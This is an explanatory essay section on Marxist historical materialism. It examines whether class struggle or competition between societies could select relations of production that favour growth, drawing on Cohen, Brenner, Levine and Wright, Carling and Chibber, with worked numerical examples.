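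#### Ruling out accident

The political theorist Samuel Bagg explains in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?* that biologists have a standard rival to functional explanation. A trait that makes no difference to survival can still become common through random fluctuations, which biologists call drift. They expect a functional explanation to account for the evidence better than drift does.

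We can test whether selection favours large factories by comparing the pattern of failures with what chance would produce. Suppose that a trade has 10 large firms and 10 small ones, and that 8 firms fail, 7 of them small. If size made no difference, at least 7 of the 8 failures would be small firms only about one time in a hundred. If just two firms had failed, both of them small, we would have learned little, because chance alone would produce that result nearly one time in four. We may therefore learn less about selection from a stable industry than from one where many firms fail.

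Ruling out luck does not show which advantage was responsible. Bagg notes that biologists studying animal behaviour can usually look to a few pressures, such as finding food, avoiding predators and winning mates. Many more pressures act on human practices, and researchers can seldom run experiments to separate them. He regards the market as an especially well-understood pressure, which helps to explain why the shoe industry is a convenient example. Even there, we would need the firms' accounts to tell whether their advantage came from cheap production or cheap credit.

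Bagg concludes that social scientists gain little from looking for adaptations, because where the evidence is good they have usually thought of the explanation already. This matters less for Marx's explanation, which has already been proposed and needs testing. But a historian who can count bankrupt shoemakers and read their ledgers has no comparable record for production relations. Some relations end when peasants run away, others when a king changes the law or a foreign army arrives, and the historian has to find out in each case whether the prospect of higher output contributed.

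## Could rational people and class struggle do the selecting?

Cohen himself explains how the prospect of higher output changes production relations by appealing to human nature and class conflict. He argues that people want to produce more with less effort, and that when the existing relations stop them, a class that could run production better eventually defeats the class in power. Critics accused him of leaving people out of history, but he thought history takes its course through people's choices. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) quotes a footnote in which he says that if a socialist revolution is inevitable, it is so "because of what men, being rational, are bound to do".

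Levine and Wright lay out the argument of the 1978 book in detail. It starts from the development thesis, which Cohen rests on the rationality and intelligence of people who lack much of what they want. In a simplified form, the rest runs:

1. Once relations of production have become fetters, keeping them would be irrational, because it would cost people a chance to reduce scarcity.
2. People replace them with the relations that are best for further growth, since it would be irrational to settle for less.
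3. The change happens through class struggle. The class best placed to develop production wins, because other people gain from its rule and take its side.

In *Forces and relations of production*, reprinted by Roemer, Cohen accepts Marx and Engels's statement that class struggle is "the immediate driving power of history", but distinguishes "immediate" from "underlying". In his view, classes bring about historical change by fighting, but the productive forces determine which class wins in the long run. Cohen agrees with Elster that game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help to explain people's strategies and the course of particular revolutions. He denies that it can explain why there was a bourgeois revolution at all.

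Richard Miller thought that if growth is good for everyone, reformers might appeal to that shared interest and avoid a revolution. Cohen replied that what is good for humanity may be bad for its rulers. He expected that nobody under socialism would be as rich as Rockefeller, and that Rockefeller would therefore oppose it. This is a good reply, but it means that growth can change the relations of production only if somebody can defeat the people who would lose by the change.

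### Does scarcity make people improve production?

In his 1982 review of G. A. Cohen's book for *The Journal of Philosophy*, the philosopher Joshua Cohen denied that rationality, intelligence and scarcity, which G. A. Cohen takes to be common to all societies so far, are enough to make productive power grow. A man who wants more grain can plough better, but he can also rob his neighbour, and a lord can take more from his serfs.

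G. A. Cohen and the philosopher Will Kymlicka replied in a 1988 paper that people's surroundings may force them to deal with one another repeatedly, and that rational people may then cooperate where growth requires it. Suppose that two neighbouring villages can each spend the winter digging ditches or raiding. If both dig, each ends the year with 3 cartloads of grain to spare. If one digs while the other raids, the raiders have 5 and the diggers none. If both raid, each has 1. In a single winter, raiding leaves a village better off whatever the other does. But if the villages expect to remain neighbours, each can dig on condition that the other does. A village that breaks the peace gains 2 cartloads once, but loses 2 in every later year because both then raid. If there is always at least an even chance of another year, peace is worth keeping.

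Raiding every year is also stable, however, because a village that digs while its neighbour raids ends up with nothing. Repeated meetings therefore make cooperation possible but not likely. Joshua Cohen makes a similar point in a note to *Minimalist Historical Materialism* (1992). He conceded that he had overstated his criticism, and that nature might impose the kind of repeated dealings that lead people to cooperate. But scarcity alone does not impose them, or even make cooperation more likely than conflict. G. A. Cohen's argument would therefore need a further fact about the natural environment that has kept out societies that would have blocked growth, and will continue to do so. Joshua Cohen thought that historical evidence might in principle establish such a fact, but he was not convinced that it had.

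A modest form of G. A. Cohen's claim about growth can survive this. People rarely forget a useful technique, so even if villages dig ditches only in the occasional peaceful decade, productive power will still rise over a thousand years. But this explains only why productive power grows, not why anybody would overthrow a set of production relations to make it grow faster.

### What lords and peasants had reason to do

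Levine and Wright ask whose scarcity and whose rationality the argument is about. They note that medieval Europe at times had nearly as many holy days as working days, so its peasants were not obviously short of leisure. They might not have been short of food either if nobody had taken part of their crop. Levine and Wright suspect that most peasants would have preferred complete stagnation without lords to slow growth with them.

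Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a village grows 1,000 sacks of grain a year, its lord takes 30 per cent, and the harvest grows by 0.1 per cent a year under lordship. If the lord went and growth stopped for good, the villagers would have all 1,000 sacks at once. If he stayed, their share would take more than 350 years to rise from 700 sacks to 1,000. The villagers therefore have a strong reason to get rid of the lord, but it has little to do with growth.

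Robert Brenner gives a fuller account of such choices in *The social basis of economic development* (1986). He argues that in nearly all settled agricultural societies before capitalism, peasants had direct access to the land and tools they needed to live, and lords lived by forcibly taking part of what the peasants produced. Neither group had to sell to survive, so neither had to keep costs as low as their competitors did.

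Peasants who could have specialised usually had good reason not to. Suppose a family needs 20 bushels of grain a year, and a mixed plot gives it 22 in a normal year and 20 in a bad one. If it grows only flax, the crop normally buys 30 bushels. In one year out of ten, grain costs three times as much and the flax buys only 10. The flax buys 28 bushels a year on average, but the family would starve within a decade or two. Brenner adds that peasants wanted many children to support them in old age and divided their land among the children, so farms became smaller.

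The lords could not do much better. A lord could not dismiss a serf who worked badly, because the serf had his own plot to live on, and supervising him was expensive. If the lord paid him to work harder, the serf would want at least what the same effort would have brought him on his own land, so the lord gained nothing. It made more sense to spend money on soldiers and take land and dues from other lords or from the peasants. Brenner calls this political accumulation and compares it to a capitalist's drive to accumulate capital. In a footnote, he credits Cohen and Elster with the point that wages would work if the lord's techniques were so superior that he could pay a serf more than the serf earned at home and still make a profit.

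Neither lords nor peasants had good reason to replace feudal relations with capitalist ones. A lord who freed his peasants would have lost his dues, and if he had also driven them off the land, they would have had no reason to stay and work for him. A lord who wanted the goods merchants brought was more likely to demand more from his serfs than to free them. Peasants who defeated their lords would have kept their plots, which would have preserved the obstacles to growth. Brenner concludes that capitalist relations first arose as an unintended result of conflicts between lords and peasants.

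Brenner's evidence comes from comparing regions of Europe, as he did at length in a 1976 article. Plague and population loss hit most of the continent in the fourteenth century, but the consequences differed. East of the Elbe, lords imposed a harsher serfdom on peasants who had previously been fairly free, while in the west peasants largely won their freedom. But in England they failed to win secure ownership of much of the land. Landlords kept control of it and let it in large farms to tenants who had to compete for leases, and these tenants raised productivity. French peasants won stronger rights to their holdings, partly because the crown wanted to tax the peasants itself. They divided their land among their heirs, and farming stagnated. Since all these regions lost population, Brenner attributes the differences to how well lords and peasants had organised themselves.

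This is strong evidence against the idea that people chose capitalist farming for the sake of growth, because the English lords wanted rent, the French peasants wanted security, and only the lords' actions happened to raise output. It is weaker evidence against Cohen's claim that relations last or disappear according to how well they suit growth, because French farming did eventually change.

Brenner also argues directly against Cohen. If capitalism is productive because competition forces everyone to cut costs, and not because it suits a particular technique, then it could have raised output greatly without any new invention. Even if a new technique did bring about capitalism, that would be an accident, and a plague or an earthquake might have had the same effect. But Cohen holds that capitalism needs a surplus large enough for regular investment, not that each new set of production relations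 needs an invention. Brenner's argument doesn't show that capitalism could have flourished with any surplus, however small.

The historian Ellen Meiksins Wood says in the London Review of Books' *Why Not Socialism?*, much as Brenner does, that the constant compulsion to improve production is specific to capitalism. Cohen can accept that, since he needs only a tendency to improve. Brenner expects some technical progress before capitalism and leaves open whether it could have added up to real economic development. But if the tendency was so weak that peasants hardly noticed it, it is unlikely to have driven them to revolt.

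### Why would others side with the better class?

In a passage of his 1978 book that Levine and Wright quote, Cohen explains how a class wins by appealing to "a general stake in stable and thriving production". The class best placed to provide such production attracts allies from other parts of society, often from people the old rulers govern. Classes unsuited to govern tend to lack confidence, and if they do seize power, they seldom keep it for long.

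Growth could do some selecting here, because its benefit gives people a reason to act. But the allies will care about their own share. In the village above, suppose a group of townsmen offer to overthrow the lord, take over the land and farm it with hired labour. The harvest would rise from 1,000 sacks to 1,200, of which the villagers would get 650 in wages. A rebel preacher offers only to abolish the lord's dues, which would leave the harvest at 1,000 sacks but let the villagers keep all of it. The villagers will support the preacher, even though his plan brings no growth.

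The townsmen could still win the villagers over by promising them 1,050 sacks and keeping 150. This is the best case for Cohen, since a class that can enlarge the harvest has more to offer. But the villagers would have to believe they will keep getting their 1,050 sacks once the townsmen own the land and command the soldiers. Unless something holds the townsmen to their promise, the villagers have good reason to prefer a smaller harvest they control.

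#### Interests and capacities

Levine and Wright's main objection is that a class may want a change without being able to make it. It also needs what they call class capacities, the organisational, ideological and material resources that a class can use in a struggle. A class may gain a great deal from new relations and still be too scattered, divided or poor to bring them about, and they see no reason why growth in the productive forces should give it the capacities it lacks.

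Levine and Wright's example is classical China, as the traditional Marxist account describes it. Production had stagnated and would have done better under different economic relations, but the state was centralised, the towns had no independence, and the ruling class absorbed successful merchants. Peasants might have gained from removing the mandarins, the scholar-officials who governed them, but they lived in scattered communities that could not act together. No class could have carried out the change, so the old relations lasted until western powers attacked. Levine and Wright hedge about whether this picture is accurate, but their argument needs only the possibility of such a society. Cohen would have to explain why the lack of a capable rival class could not last, which would require explaining where rival classes come from.

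Levine and Wright also doubt Marx's expectation that industry would make workers stronger. Large factories bring workers together, but telecommunications and cheap transport let firms divide production among several countries, and modern weapons make uprisings harder. Racial divisions and separate job ladders set workers against one another. Cohen says that capitalism's ills make workers more militant and that each crisis is worse than the last. Levine and Wright reply that he has given up the labour theory of value, which Marxists usually used to predict worsening crises, and has not replaced it.

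Levine and Wright grant that Cohen's functional explanation would be legitimate if the growth of the productive forces also built up the capacity of the class that needs to win. They ask only for a plausible case that this happens, not a full description of how. So they disagree with Cohen more about historical fact than about what an explanation requires. They could be wrong about China and modern workers, but Cohen would have to show this by studying how particular classes became organised.

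### Why might a rational serf stay at home?

Suppose that 1,000 serfs could overthrow their lord and introduce relations under which production would grow. Each would gain 100 silver pennies from success, whether or not he had fought. Joining the revolt costs a serf 10 in lost work and danger, and each one who joins raises the chance of success by one in a thousand. The table shows what one serf can expect on average:

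| | The other 999 join | Nobody else joins |
|---|---|---|
| He joins | 90 | −9.9 |
| He stays at home | 99.9 | 0 |

In both columns a serf is 9.9 better off staying at home, because joining costs him 10 and adds only 0.1 to his expected gain. Economists call this the free-rider problem. If every serf reasons this way, nobody revolts and everybody gets 0, although each would have had 90 if all had joined. Making the new relations more productive helps very little, because even if the gain to each serf rose from 100 to 1,000, joining would add only 1 to his expected gain and would still cost him 10.

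The free-rider problem is a serious difficulty for Cohen's division of labour between game theory and Marx. He thinks that game theory can describe the manoeuvres within a struggle while the productive forces determine the final outcome. But the problem concerns whether the rising class will fight at all, so it affects the outcome too.

Levine and Wright think the problem disappears once we recognise that people join revolts to express anger, solidarity and conviction as well as to obtain results. If fighting beside his neighbours is worth more than 9.9 to a serf, he will join. Villages can also shame or fine those who stay at home, and these penalties may work because villagers must keep dealing with one another, as in the repeated dealings Cohen and Kymlicka describe. There have been many revolts, so people do overcome the problem. But a serf's anger may depend on his lord's cruelty, and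 his loyalty on his religion, and neither is necessarily strongest where new relations would raise output most. Levine and Wright therefore ask whether relations that hold back production reliably make people willing to sacrifice themselves, and find no argument in Cohen that they do.

### The cost of getting there

Even workers who can act together may prefer to keep capitalism. Cohen says that workers who vote for capitalist parties are not simply dupes, because they can see how hard a socialist transformation would be. He expects them to attempt it only in a severe crisis, when its dangers become "comparatively tolerable". Levine and Wright object that he does not apply this point to the rest of his theory. Cohen criticizes advanced capitalism for using its growing productive power to make more goods when it could give people more free time. But a society can be wasteful in that way for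 a long time without any crisis, and its workers may be getting richer meanwhile.

The political scientist Adam Przeworski, another contributor to Roemer's collection, turned the point about costs into a general argument. Employers who expect to lose their property stop investing in it, so incomes fall before any new system can work. Suppose a worker earns 100 a year under capitalism, and a transition to socialism would cut this to 60 for ten years and then raise it to 120 for good. He would lose 400 during the transition and need another twenty years at the higher income to make it up, so he loses overall if he has fewer than thirty years left to live, though a young worker would gain. Employers can also offer a compromise in which workers let them keep their profits and they invest enough of the money to keep wages rising. Workers may rationally accept this even if they believe socialism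 would be better once it was working.

The example ignores what workers want for their children, which may count for a lot. But if Przeworski is right, the new relations must not only be better for production but also be reachable by a bearable transition, which depends partly on how quickly employers can move their money abroad. In a functional explanation, the relations should change because the new ones would be better for production, whereas here two countries that would gain equally from socialism could make opposite choices.

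### Does the account supply a mechanism?

By the previous section's conditions for a mechanism, Cohen's account is strong on retention and weak on variation. It explains retention well because a class that wins can write its relations into law and defend them. Brenner emphasises that lords and peasants both organised themselves for this purpose, the lords in bands of knights with castles and the peasants in village communities. But the same organisation makes variation scarce. Few people tried other relations, and nobody had set out to create the first capitalist farms.

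The benefit brings about the change mainly by attracting allies who expect to gain. This fails where growth goes mostly to the new rulers, or where potential allies cannot organise or bear the losses involved. Cohen does not estimate how long the struggle should take, so it is hard to say whether the change would come fast enough. To rule out accident, a historian would need to show that, across many struggles, the winner was usually the class that would have raised output most. Brenner's comparison covers only a few cases, and France does not fit, because the peasants there won a good deal and production suffered as a result.

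Cohen's account probably works best for parts of the process, such as how a rising class may gain support by offering people a larger income. Cohen admitted that it does not explain why the class that offers growth should regularly win.

Brenner does allow one case in which powerful people could choose capitalist relations for their results. Once capitalism had produced lasting growth in one country, rulers and lords elsewhere could see its effects and might try to introduce it at home. When the Prussian king abolished serfdom in 1807, his ministers could study English farming. The first landlords who let their land to competing tenants had no such example.

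## Could competition between societies do the selecting?

Besides the example of English farming, Prussia's ministers had a military reason to free the serfs in 1807. Napoleon had crushed the Prussian army the year before, and the reformers hoped that free peasants would pay more tax and fight harder. Pressure from rival societies could matter even where no class inside a society is willing or able to change its relations of production. Societies that produce more might conquer the others, ruin their trades with cheap goods or frighten their rulers into reform, so relations that hold production back would gradually become rare.

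The philosopher Christopher Bertram discussed competition between countries in *International Competition in Historical Materialism* (1990). Other writers have given different accounts of what competes, where new relations of production come from and how they spread.

### Three versions of the idea

In *Analytical Marxism and Historical Materialism* (1993), the sociologist Alan Carling models the theory on modern biology, which uses genetics to explain how new species originate and natural selection to explain what happens to them. In his account, class struggle produces new relations of production, and competition between societies determines what happens to those relations. He calls this competitive primacy. He rejects what he calls intentional primacy, Cohen's view that relations of production that go with superior productive forces prevail because people act together to gain the benefits.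 That would require people to create a social structure on purpose, which Carling thinks they cannot do. He claims only that competitive primacy "may even be true".

Carling's idea of competition includes more than war. *Editorial Perspectives*, which he wrote with Paul Wetherly for Science & Society in 2006, lists economic competition, military conflict, ideological struggle and differences in how people bring up the young.

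Chibber (2011), in *What Is Living and What Is Dead in the Marxist Theory*, describes how Carling applies the idea to the rise of capitalism. Carling borrows Brenner's comparison of regions after the Black Death, but treats the outcomes as lasting "French", "Polish" and "English" types of feudalism. No single power unites Europe, so the types survive side by side. Population repeatedly grows and collapses, and each collapse weakens the lords' hold and reopens the fight over land. Sooner or later, a region of the English type turns capitalist.

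This gives variation a better chance than a single revolution would. If an English-type region had a one in ten chance of turning capitalist at each collapse, a single region would have about a two in three chance of doing so within ten collapses. With five such regions, the chance that at least one would turn capitalist would be the same after only two collapses. With fewer regions or longer gaps between collapses, "sooner or later" could mean a very long time.

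Paul Nolan takes Darwin more literally than Carling, whose selection is Darwinian by analogy because social forms can spread without anyone having more children. According to Science & Society, Nolan holds that social forms spread because the people who live by them reproduce more than others do. If families under one kind of land tenure raise three children to adulthood and families under another raise two, the first kind becomes more common as the children take over the land. Nolan and Carling both doubt that human rationality is reliable enough for the role Cohen gave it, though Carling extends the doubt to recent history.

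The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed "military–economic adaptationism" in 2015 to explain when technological determinism, the idea that technology has tendencies of its own that shape society, is plausible. He argues that military and economic competition limits how technology and society can develop together. People may organise work around a new machine in many ways, but groups that organise it badly are likely to lose to groups that do it well. On this account, competition selects a technology together with the arrangements for using it. Dafoe was not defending Marx, whose theory needs competition to select relations of production.

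### What does a society pass on?

In *Analytical Marxism and the debate on social evolution* (2002), Carling quotes a biologist's rule that a population evolves by natural selection if its members multiply, vary and pass on their characteristics. Societies clearly vary, but it is harder to say what counts as a society multiplying or passing on its characteristics.

When Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the last of Poland in 1795, the Polish state disappeared, but lords on its former lands went on using serf labour. In England the state survived while the relations of production changed. So we cannot learn which relations of production survive by counting which states do. The sociologist W. G. Runciman, in *On the tendency of human societies to form varieties*, insists that a theory of social evolution must say what social selection selects. For Marx's purposes, it has to be relations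 of production.

A unit of selection smaller than a whole society might help. Runciman, in *The Theory of Cultural and Social Selection*, treats social behaviour as people acting out information that passes between them at three levels, biological, cultural and social, with variation and competition at each. Carling's article *The Darwinian Weberian* connects this theory with competitive primacy. A form of tenancy could spread from one estate to the next without any state falling. But this would be competition between estates rather than between societies, and it would depend on a market. Brenner argued that lords and peasants did not have to compete in the market before capitalism.

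Inheritance is just as difficult. In the seventeenth century English colonists set up family farms in New England and slave plantations in Barbados, so colonies with the same parent society had quite different relations of production. A Marxist could reply that the productive forces explain the difference, because sugar needed one kind of labour force and mixed farming another. That may be right, but then the colonies did not inherit their relations of production, and selection between societies depends on those relations being inherited reliably.

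Nolan's version is less open to this problem, because children tend to grow up in their parents' way of life. The process is slow, but it could have worked in prehistory. If two peoples start out the same size, and one grows by 0.2 per cent a year and the other by 0.1 per cent, the first will make up nearly three-quarters of their combined population after a thousand years.

But this process selects for the number of surviving children, which is not the same as productive power. Early farmers could feed many more people from the same land than foragers could, yet some anthropologists think they worked longer hours for their food. By Cohen's measure, which counts the labour time needed for necessities, such a change lowers productive power, though Nolan's process would still favour it.

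### Does war reward productivity?

Chibber objects to Carling that war selects for military capacity, and productivity is only one contributor to that. Tactics, ideology, political organisation and size also matter. Carling grants that a "large and lumbering empire" might overcome a smaller and technically more advanced rival. If a kingdom of one million people produces 30 per cent more than they need, its surplus can feed 300,000 extra people. An empire of ten million that produces only 10 per cent more than they need can feed an extra million.

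Russia's victory over Sweden in the Great Northern War of 1700 to 1721 looks like a case of this kind. Most Swedish peasants were free, while Russia drafted serfs into its army. We cannot easily say which country was more productive per head, but Russia had several times as many people.

War could still select for productivity. The philosopher Elliott Sober explains in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008) that there is selection for a trait when having it causes better survival and reproduction. If productive societies survive more often because their output pays for better armies, war selects for both productivity and military strength. The objection is then that productivity will make only a small difference to which societies survive where size and generalship decide most wars.

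Cohen's claim is also about relations that make the productive forces grow, and faster growth takes time to produce enough extra output to support a stronger army. If a small country adopts relations that make its output grow 0.1 per cent a year faster than that of a neighbour ten times its size, it will take about 2,300 years to match the neighbour's total output. If its output grows 1 per cent a year faster, it will take about 230. Until then, its survival must depend on something other than greater total output. Chibber therefore thinks that Carling's argument owes its plausibility to the example he chose. Capitalism was so much more productive than earlier systems that it could plausibly win most contests, but no earlier system had a comparable lead over the others.

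### Do conquerors bring their relations with them?

In the introduction to the *Grundrisse*, Marx distinguished three results of conquest. The victors may impose their own mode of production, as he thought the English had done in Ireland and partly in India. They may leave the existing one in place and live on tribute, as the Turks and the Romans did. Or the two modes may combine into something new, as he thought had partly happened after the Germanic conquests.

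Only the first result spreads the victors' relations intact, and Chibber argues that it takes far more power than winning the war does. The victors would have to take control of land and labour from people already organised to defend them, and then keep the new arrangements running. The Manchus, who took Beijing in 1644, governed China largely through the existing administration, and most Chinese landlords and tenants carried on much as before. Conquest spreads relations most reliably where the conquerors also replace the people, as British settlers did in much of North America and Australia. Chibber notes that Carling's theory does not exclude such replacement.

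Marx and Engels suggested in *The German Ideology* that conquerors who settle in a country have to adopt a form of community that fits the productive forces they find there, or change to one later. If so, conquest need not disturb the match between forces and relations, whoever wins. But the match would come from the conquerors adapting to conditions in the conquered country, not from war, and a Marxist would still have to explain how those conditions make them adapt.

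#### Copying a rival

Rulers may also copy a stronger neighbour before it attacks. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that states adopt new technology to avoid vulnerability to attack or coercion, and that competition between states makes leaders more willing to promote it. This supports the general idea of adaptation under threat well, but it supports Marx's theory less directly, because a ruler can buy the same guns as his rival without changing who controls the land.

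Changing that is much more dangerous for him. Chibber points out that rulers would have to dismantle the relations on which their power rests, and that even those who try may get something they did not intend. Russia's defeat in the Crimean War, which ended in 1856, helped to persuade Tsar Alexander II to free the serfs in 1861. The reform left much of the peasants' land under the control of village communes, which were collectively responsible for the payments due on it, a system very different from English tenant farming.

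The Russian case shows that rivalry can change relations of production even against the interests of many lords. But Elster would call the explanation intentional, because the tsar acted on what he expected from the reform. Rivalry made the benefit urgent, and the tsar pursued it with imperfect foresight.

### Enough societies and enough time

We need many trials to tell selection apart from luck. Suppose that one of ten societies in a region has new relations of production, and that whenever a society with the new relations fights one with the old, the loser adopts the winner's relations. If the new relations win 11 of every 21 such fights, they have about a 15 per cent chance of spreading to the whole region. Relations with no advantage would still have a 10 per cent chance, so finding one kind of relations everywhere would be weak evidence that it had an advantage. If the new relations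 started in one of a hundred societies, the chances would be about 9 per cent with the advantage and 1 per cent without it, and the same finding would be much stronger evidence.

Europe in 1500 had several hundred political units, if we count the small principalities. But neighbours often had much the same relations of production and belonged to the same empires and alliances, so there were far fewer independent trials than units.

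Competition must also act faster than whatever else changes relations of production. The statistician Cosma Shalizi remarks in his notebook *Historical Materialism* that a culture dies out if its people stop eating or having children, but also if an army, a plague or a spreading desert destroys it, or if its people adopt foreign ways. He concludes that the primacy of production does not follow from the fact that people have to eat.

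We can estimate how much such other causes matter with a simple model. Half of all societies begin with relations that promote growth. Competition raises the odds of a society having such relations by a tenth each century, so in the first century it alone would take their share from 50 to just over 52 per cent. In each century some societies of both kinds also switch to the other kind for unrelated reasons, such as a royal marriage or a religious reform. The share eventually settles at a level that depends on how often this happens:

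| Societies that switch for unrelated reasons each century | Long-run share with relations that promote growth |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 59% |
| 1 in 5 | 54% |

With no competition the share would stay at 50 per cent. Even in the first row the share takes about 2,500 years to reach 85 per cent, and by then the productive forces may have changed so much that other relations suit them better. Historians could estimate the real rates only roughly, but the table shows why real competition could have little visible effect. Carling seems to accept something like the lower rows when he writes, in a passage Chibber quotes, that history may show only "a bias weaker than a tendency but considerably stronger than nothing at all".

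### Explaining the pattern and explaining the case

Even if competition worked quickly, it could explain why wage labour is common among the societies of a region but not why the first of them adopted it, which Cohen's theory was also meant to explain. Carling explains the first adoption by class struggle, in which wage labour's effect on output need not play any part.

If a country adopted wage labour later, because a more productive neighbour conquered it or frightened its rulers into adopting it, the neighbour's higher output does help to explain why that particular country has it. But Cohen claimed that a society has relations that suit the level of its own productive forces, and a colony may receive relations designed for somebody else's. In 1793 the British turned the revenue collectors of Bengal into landowners, hoping that they would improve their estates as English landlords did,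 but most of them lived off the rents.

Dafoe allows for both kinds of explanation by distinguishing scales of analysis. People's choices may decide how one community uses a technology, while across many communities and long periods competition leaves less choice. This distinction is sensible, but it limits what a Marxist can explain with the theory of history. Someone who wants to know why serfdom ended in a particular province would have to study that province, because she could learn from the theory only that the new relations there were of a kind likely to last.

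### Does the change still come from within?

Andrew Levine and Elliott Sober raise the most basic difficulty in *A Reply to Paul Nolan's 'What's Darwinian About Historical Materialism?'* (2003). In Darwin's theory, the environment drives evolution from outside by natural selection, whereas in Marx's, contradictions inside a society move it from feudalism to capitalism and then to socialism. If competition between societies does the selecting, a society without rivals could keep its old relations of production indefinitely, however badly they suited its productive forces.

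Japan comes close to a test case. Its rulers severely restricted foreign contact from the 1630s, and their regime lasted until 1868, fifteen years after American warships arrived to demand trade. This fits the competitive account well but does not rule out Marx's, since commerce had grown and peasants had often protested long before the ships came.

Marx did give rivalry a role in the spread of capitalism. He and Engels wrote in the *Communist Manifesto* that the bourgeoisie compels all nations, "on pain of extinction", to adopt its mode of production. But they presented this pressure as the bourgeoisie's creation, and Carling needs competition to work in earlier periods too. A defender could say that the whole system of societies develops, so that no rival is outside it. This is coherent, but it changes what fettering means. Cohen's later account compares a society's relations with any alternative,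 whereas under competition only the alternatives that rivals have actually adopted matter. A society can then safely fall far short of its potential if its neighbours do too.

Science & Society also acknowledges that competitive primacy has clear implications for socialist practice, but that these are hard to reconcile with Marxist opposition to markets. Presumably a socialist country would have to produce at least as well as its capitalist rivals, and could not count on their relations of production collapsing first.

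The economist David Laibman tries to keep the source of change inside society by returning to human intention. He agrees with Cohen that purposeful action is central, but thinks its effects on history are indirect. People who work with foresight change their tools and skills, and the ruling class then has the problem of motivating and controlling workers who do not share its interests. A master can force a slave to dig, but force works less well when the work needs care and judgement, so he may come to prefer a serf with a plot of his own or a worker he can dismiss.

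Laibman arranges primitive communism, slavery, feudalism, capitalism and modern communism as a ladder of stages, and identifies the precondition, contradiction and contribution of each. The order is fixed, but only for what he calls the abstract social totality. Real societies may take different paths at different speeds, and each stage is a potential that people have to realise. The problem of control is a more definite source of variation than "class struggle", because we can tell from it what goes wrong for the rulers and roughly when. It also involves the productive forces directly, through the kind of work they require.

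But the ladder is hard to test. If a society skips a stage or goes backwards, Laibman can say that it departed from the abstract order for local reasons. Evidence for the ladder would have to show what he takes for granted, that rulers in many unconnected places loosened their hold on workers as the work came to need more skill. American planters are an awkward case, because they hired out enslaved blacksmiths and carpenters for wages, and sometimes let them keep part of the money, without giving up slavery.

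## How much of the theory survives in weaker form?

Neither class struggle nor competition between societies seems able to regularly select the relations of production that would make output grow fastest. Some defenders of Marx responded with weaker claims: that relations only have to be good enough for growth, or that better ones merely have some advantage over worse ones. A much cruder mechanism is enough to support these claims, but they also explain less.

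Cohen's 1978 theory needs what Chibber calls the optimality thesis, that societies get the relations best suited to the further growth of their productive forces. Without it, the theory faces Tollefson's worry that other relations might have suited the forces equally well. Marx and Engels hardly noticed the problem. The philosopher Ben Burgis reports in Jacobin that Cohen later attributed this to their picturing a single new society growing in the womb of the old one, rather than several candidates to replace it.

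### From the best relations to good enough ones

Wright gave up the optimality thesis in *Reconstructing Marxism* (1992), which he wrote with Levine and Sober. According to Foley (2012), in *Reconstructing Marxism Review*, the book rejects a "strong" historical materialism, in which the growth of the forces drives societies through a necessary sequence, in favour of a "weak" one. Wright summarised the replacement for his students in lecture notes, the University of Wisconsin's *Critiques & Reconstructions of Classical Historical Materialism* (2008). He puts two claims in place of optimality:

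- **Functional compatibility:** a society's relations of production are of a kind that at least allows the forces to develop. Where several kinds would do, local circumstances decide between them.
- **Functional superiority:** where two kinds are historically possible and one encourages growth more, that one is likelier to prevail, other things being equal.

Suppose serfdom has stopped output from growing in some province. Small family farms would let it grow by 0.2 per cent a year, common land worked by the village by 0.3 per cent, and large farms with hired labour by 0.6 per cent. The optimality thesis implies that the province should get hired labour. The compatibility claim allows any of the three. If only family farms and common land are feasible, the superiority claim makes common land the likelier outcome, but family farms could still emerge.

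Wright notes that biologists don't expect perfection either. As Stephen Jay Gould argued, animals have many features that could be better, because natural selection can act only on the variations that happen to occur.

Compatibility needs only negative selection, in which bad relations create pressures that make people more likely to abandon them. Van Parijs's account would be enough, since in it people keep changing their arrangements until life is tolerable and need not know which arrangement is best. Superiority also requires either that people can compare the two arrangements or that the arrangements compete, and it requires that faster growth helps an arrangement win more often than it hinders it.

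Wright's superiority claim also depends heavily on what counts as "historically possible". The villagers may be unable to farm in common because they cannot agree on who should plough, or because the lord's soldiers would stop them. The claim counts such changes as impossible, so it avoids the objection about class capacities that Wright and Levine had raised against Cohen. But a historian who decides only afterwards which changes were possible can make the tendency fit almost any record.

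A weak tendency is hard to detect, too. Suppose the better of two available arrangements prevails six times out of ten. In 20 independent cases, we would expect it to prevail in 12. But if growth made no difference, there would still be about a one in four chance of it prevailing in 12 or more. To tell the two apart reliably, a historian would need something like 150 independent cases, and even 20 are hard to find.

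Chibber thinks the weaker theory is more plausible than Cohen's but hardly a version of it. If only one set of relations could follow serfdom, the needs of the productive forces explain the outcome and class struggle only brings it about. If three sets could follow, the forces explain why the outcome is one of the three, and class struggle explains which. The more sets the forces allow, the more of the outcome class struggle explains. He concludes that the theory Wright, Levine and Sober defend is really a class-struggle theory of history.

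That seems right about the choice among the three. It doesn't follow that history could have gone anywhere, and Chibber doesn't think it could have. What people own largely settles what they must do to make a living, so property relations limit their choices even where productive power does not. The compatibility claim also still rules out some combinations, such as a computer industry worked mainly by slaves, though fewer than Marx hoped.

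### Advance is likelier than regression

Old relations of production become unsuitable only if the productive forces grow. Wright accepts Joshua Cohen's 1982 objection that scarcity and rationality do not guarantee growth, so he weakens the development thesis. He claims only that the forces are more likely to advance than to regress, and in any given century they may well do neither.

His example begins 10,000 years ago. Suppose that in each century there is a 0.1 chance of a significant advance and a 0.9 chance of stagnation, and ignore regression for the moment. The chance of *n* centuries in a row without an advance is 0.9ⁿ:

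| Centuries | Chance of no advance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 0.015 |

The University of Wisconsin notes misplace these figures, giving 0.35 for four centuries and 0.01 for ten, but correcting them does not affect the argument. An advance is unlikely in any one century but almost certain over 4,000 years, and if people keep the advances they make, productive power can only increase.

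The outcome therefore depends heavily on how often people lose what they have gained. Suppose that each century also brings a 0.05 chance of a regression that cancels one advance. After 40 centuries, there is only about a 73 per cent chance that productive power is higher than it was at the start. If the chance of regression is 0.01, this rises to about 95 per cent. A small, isolated people can lose a craft when the few who know it die, so Wright's claim is more likely to hold for large societies that trade and keep records.

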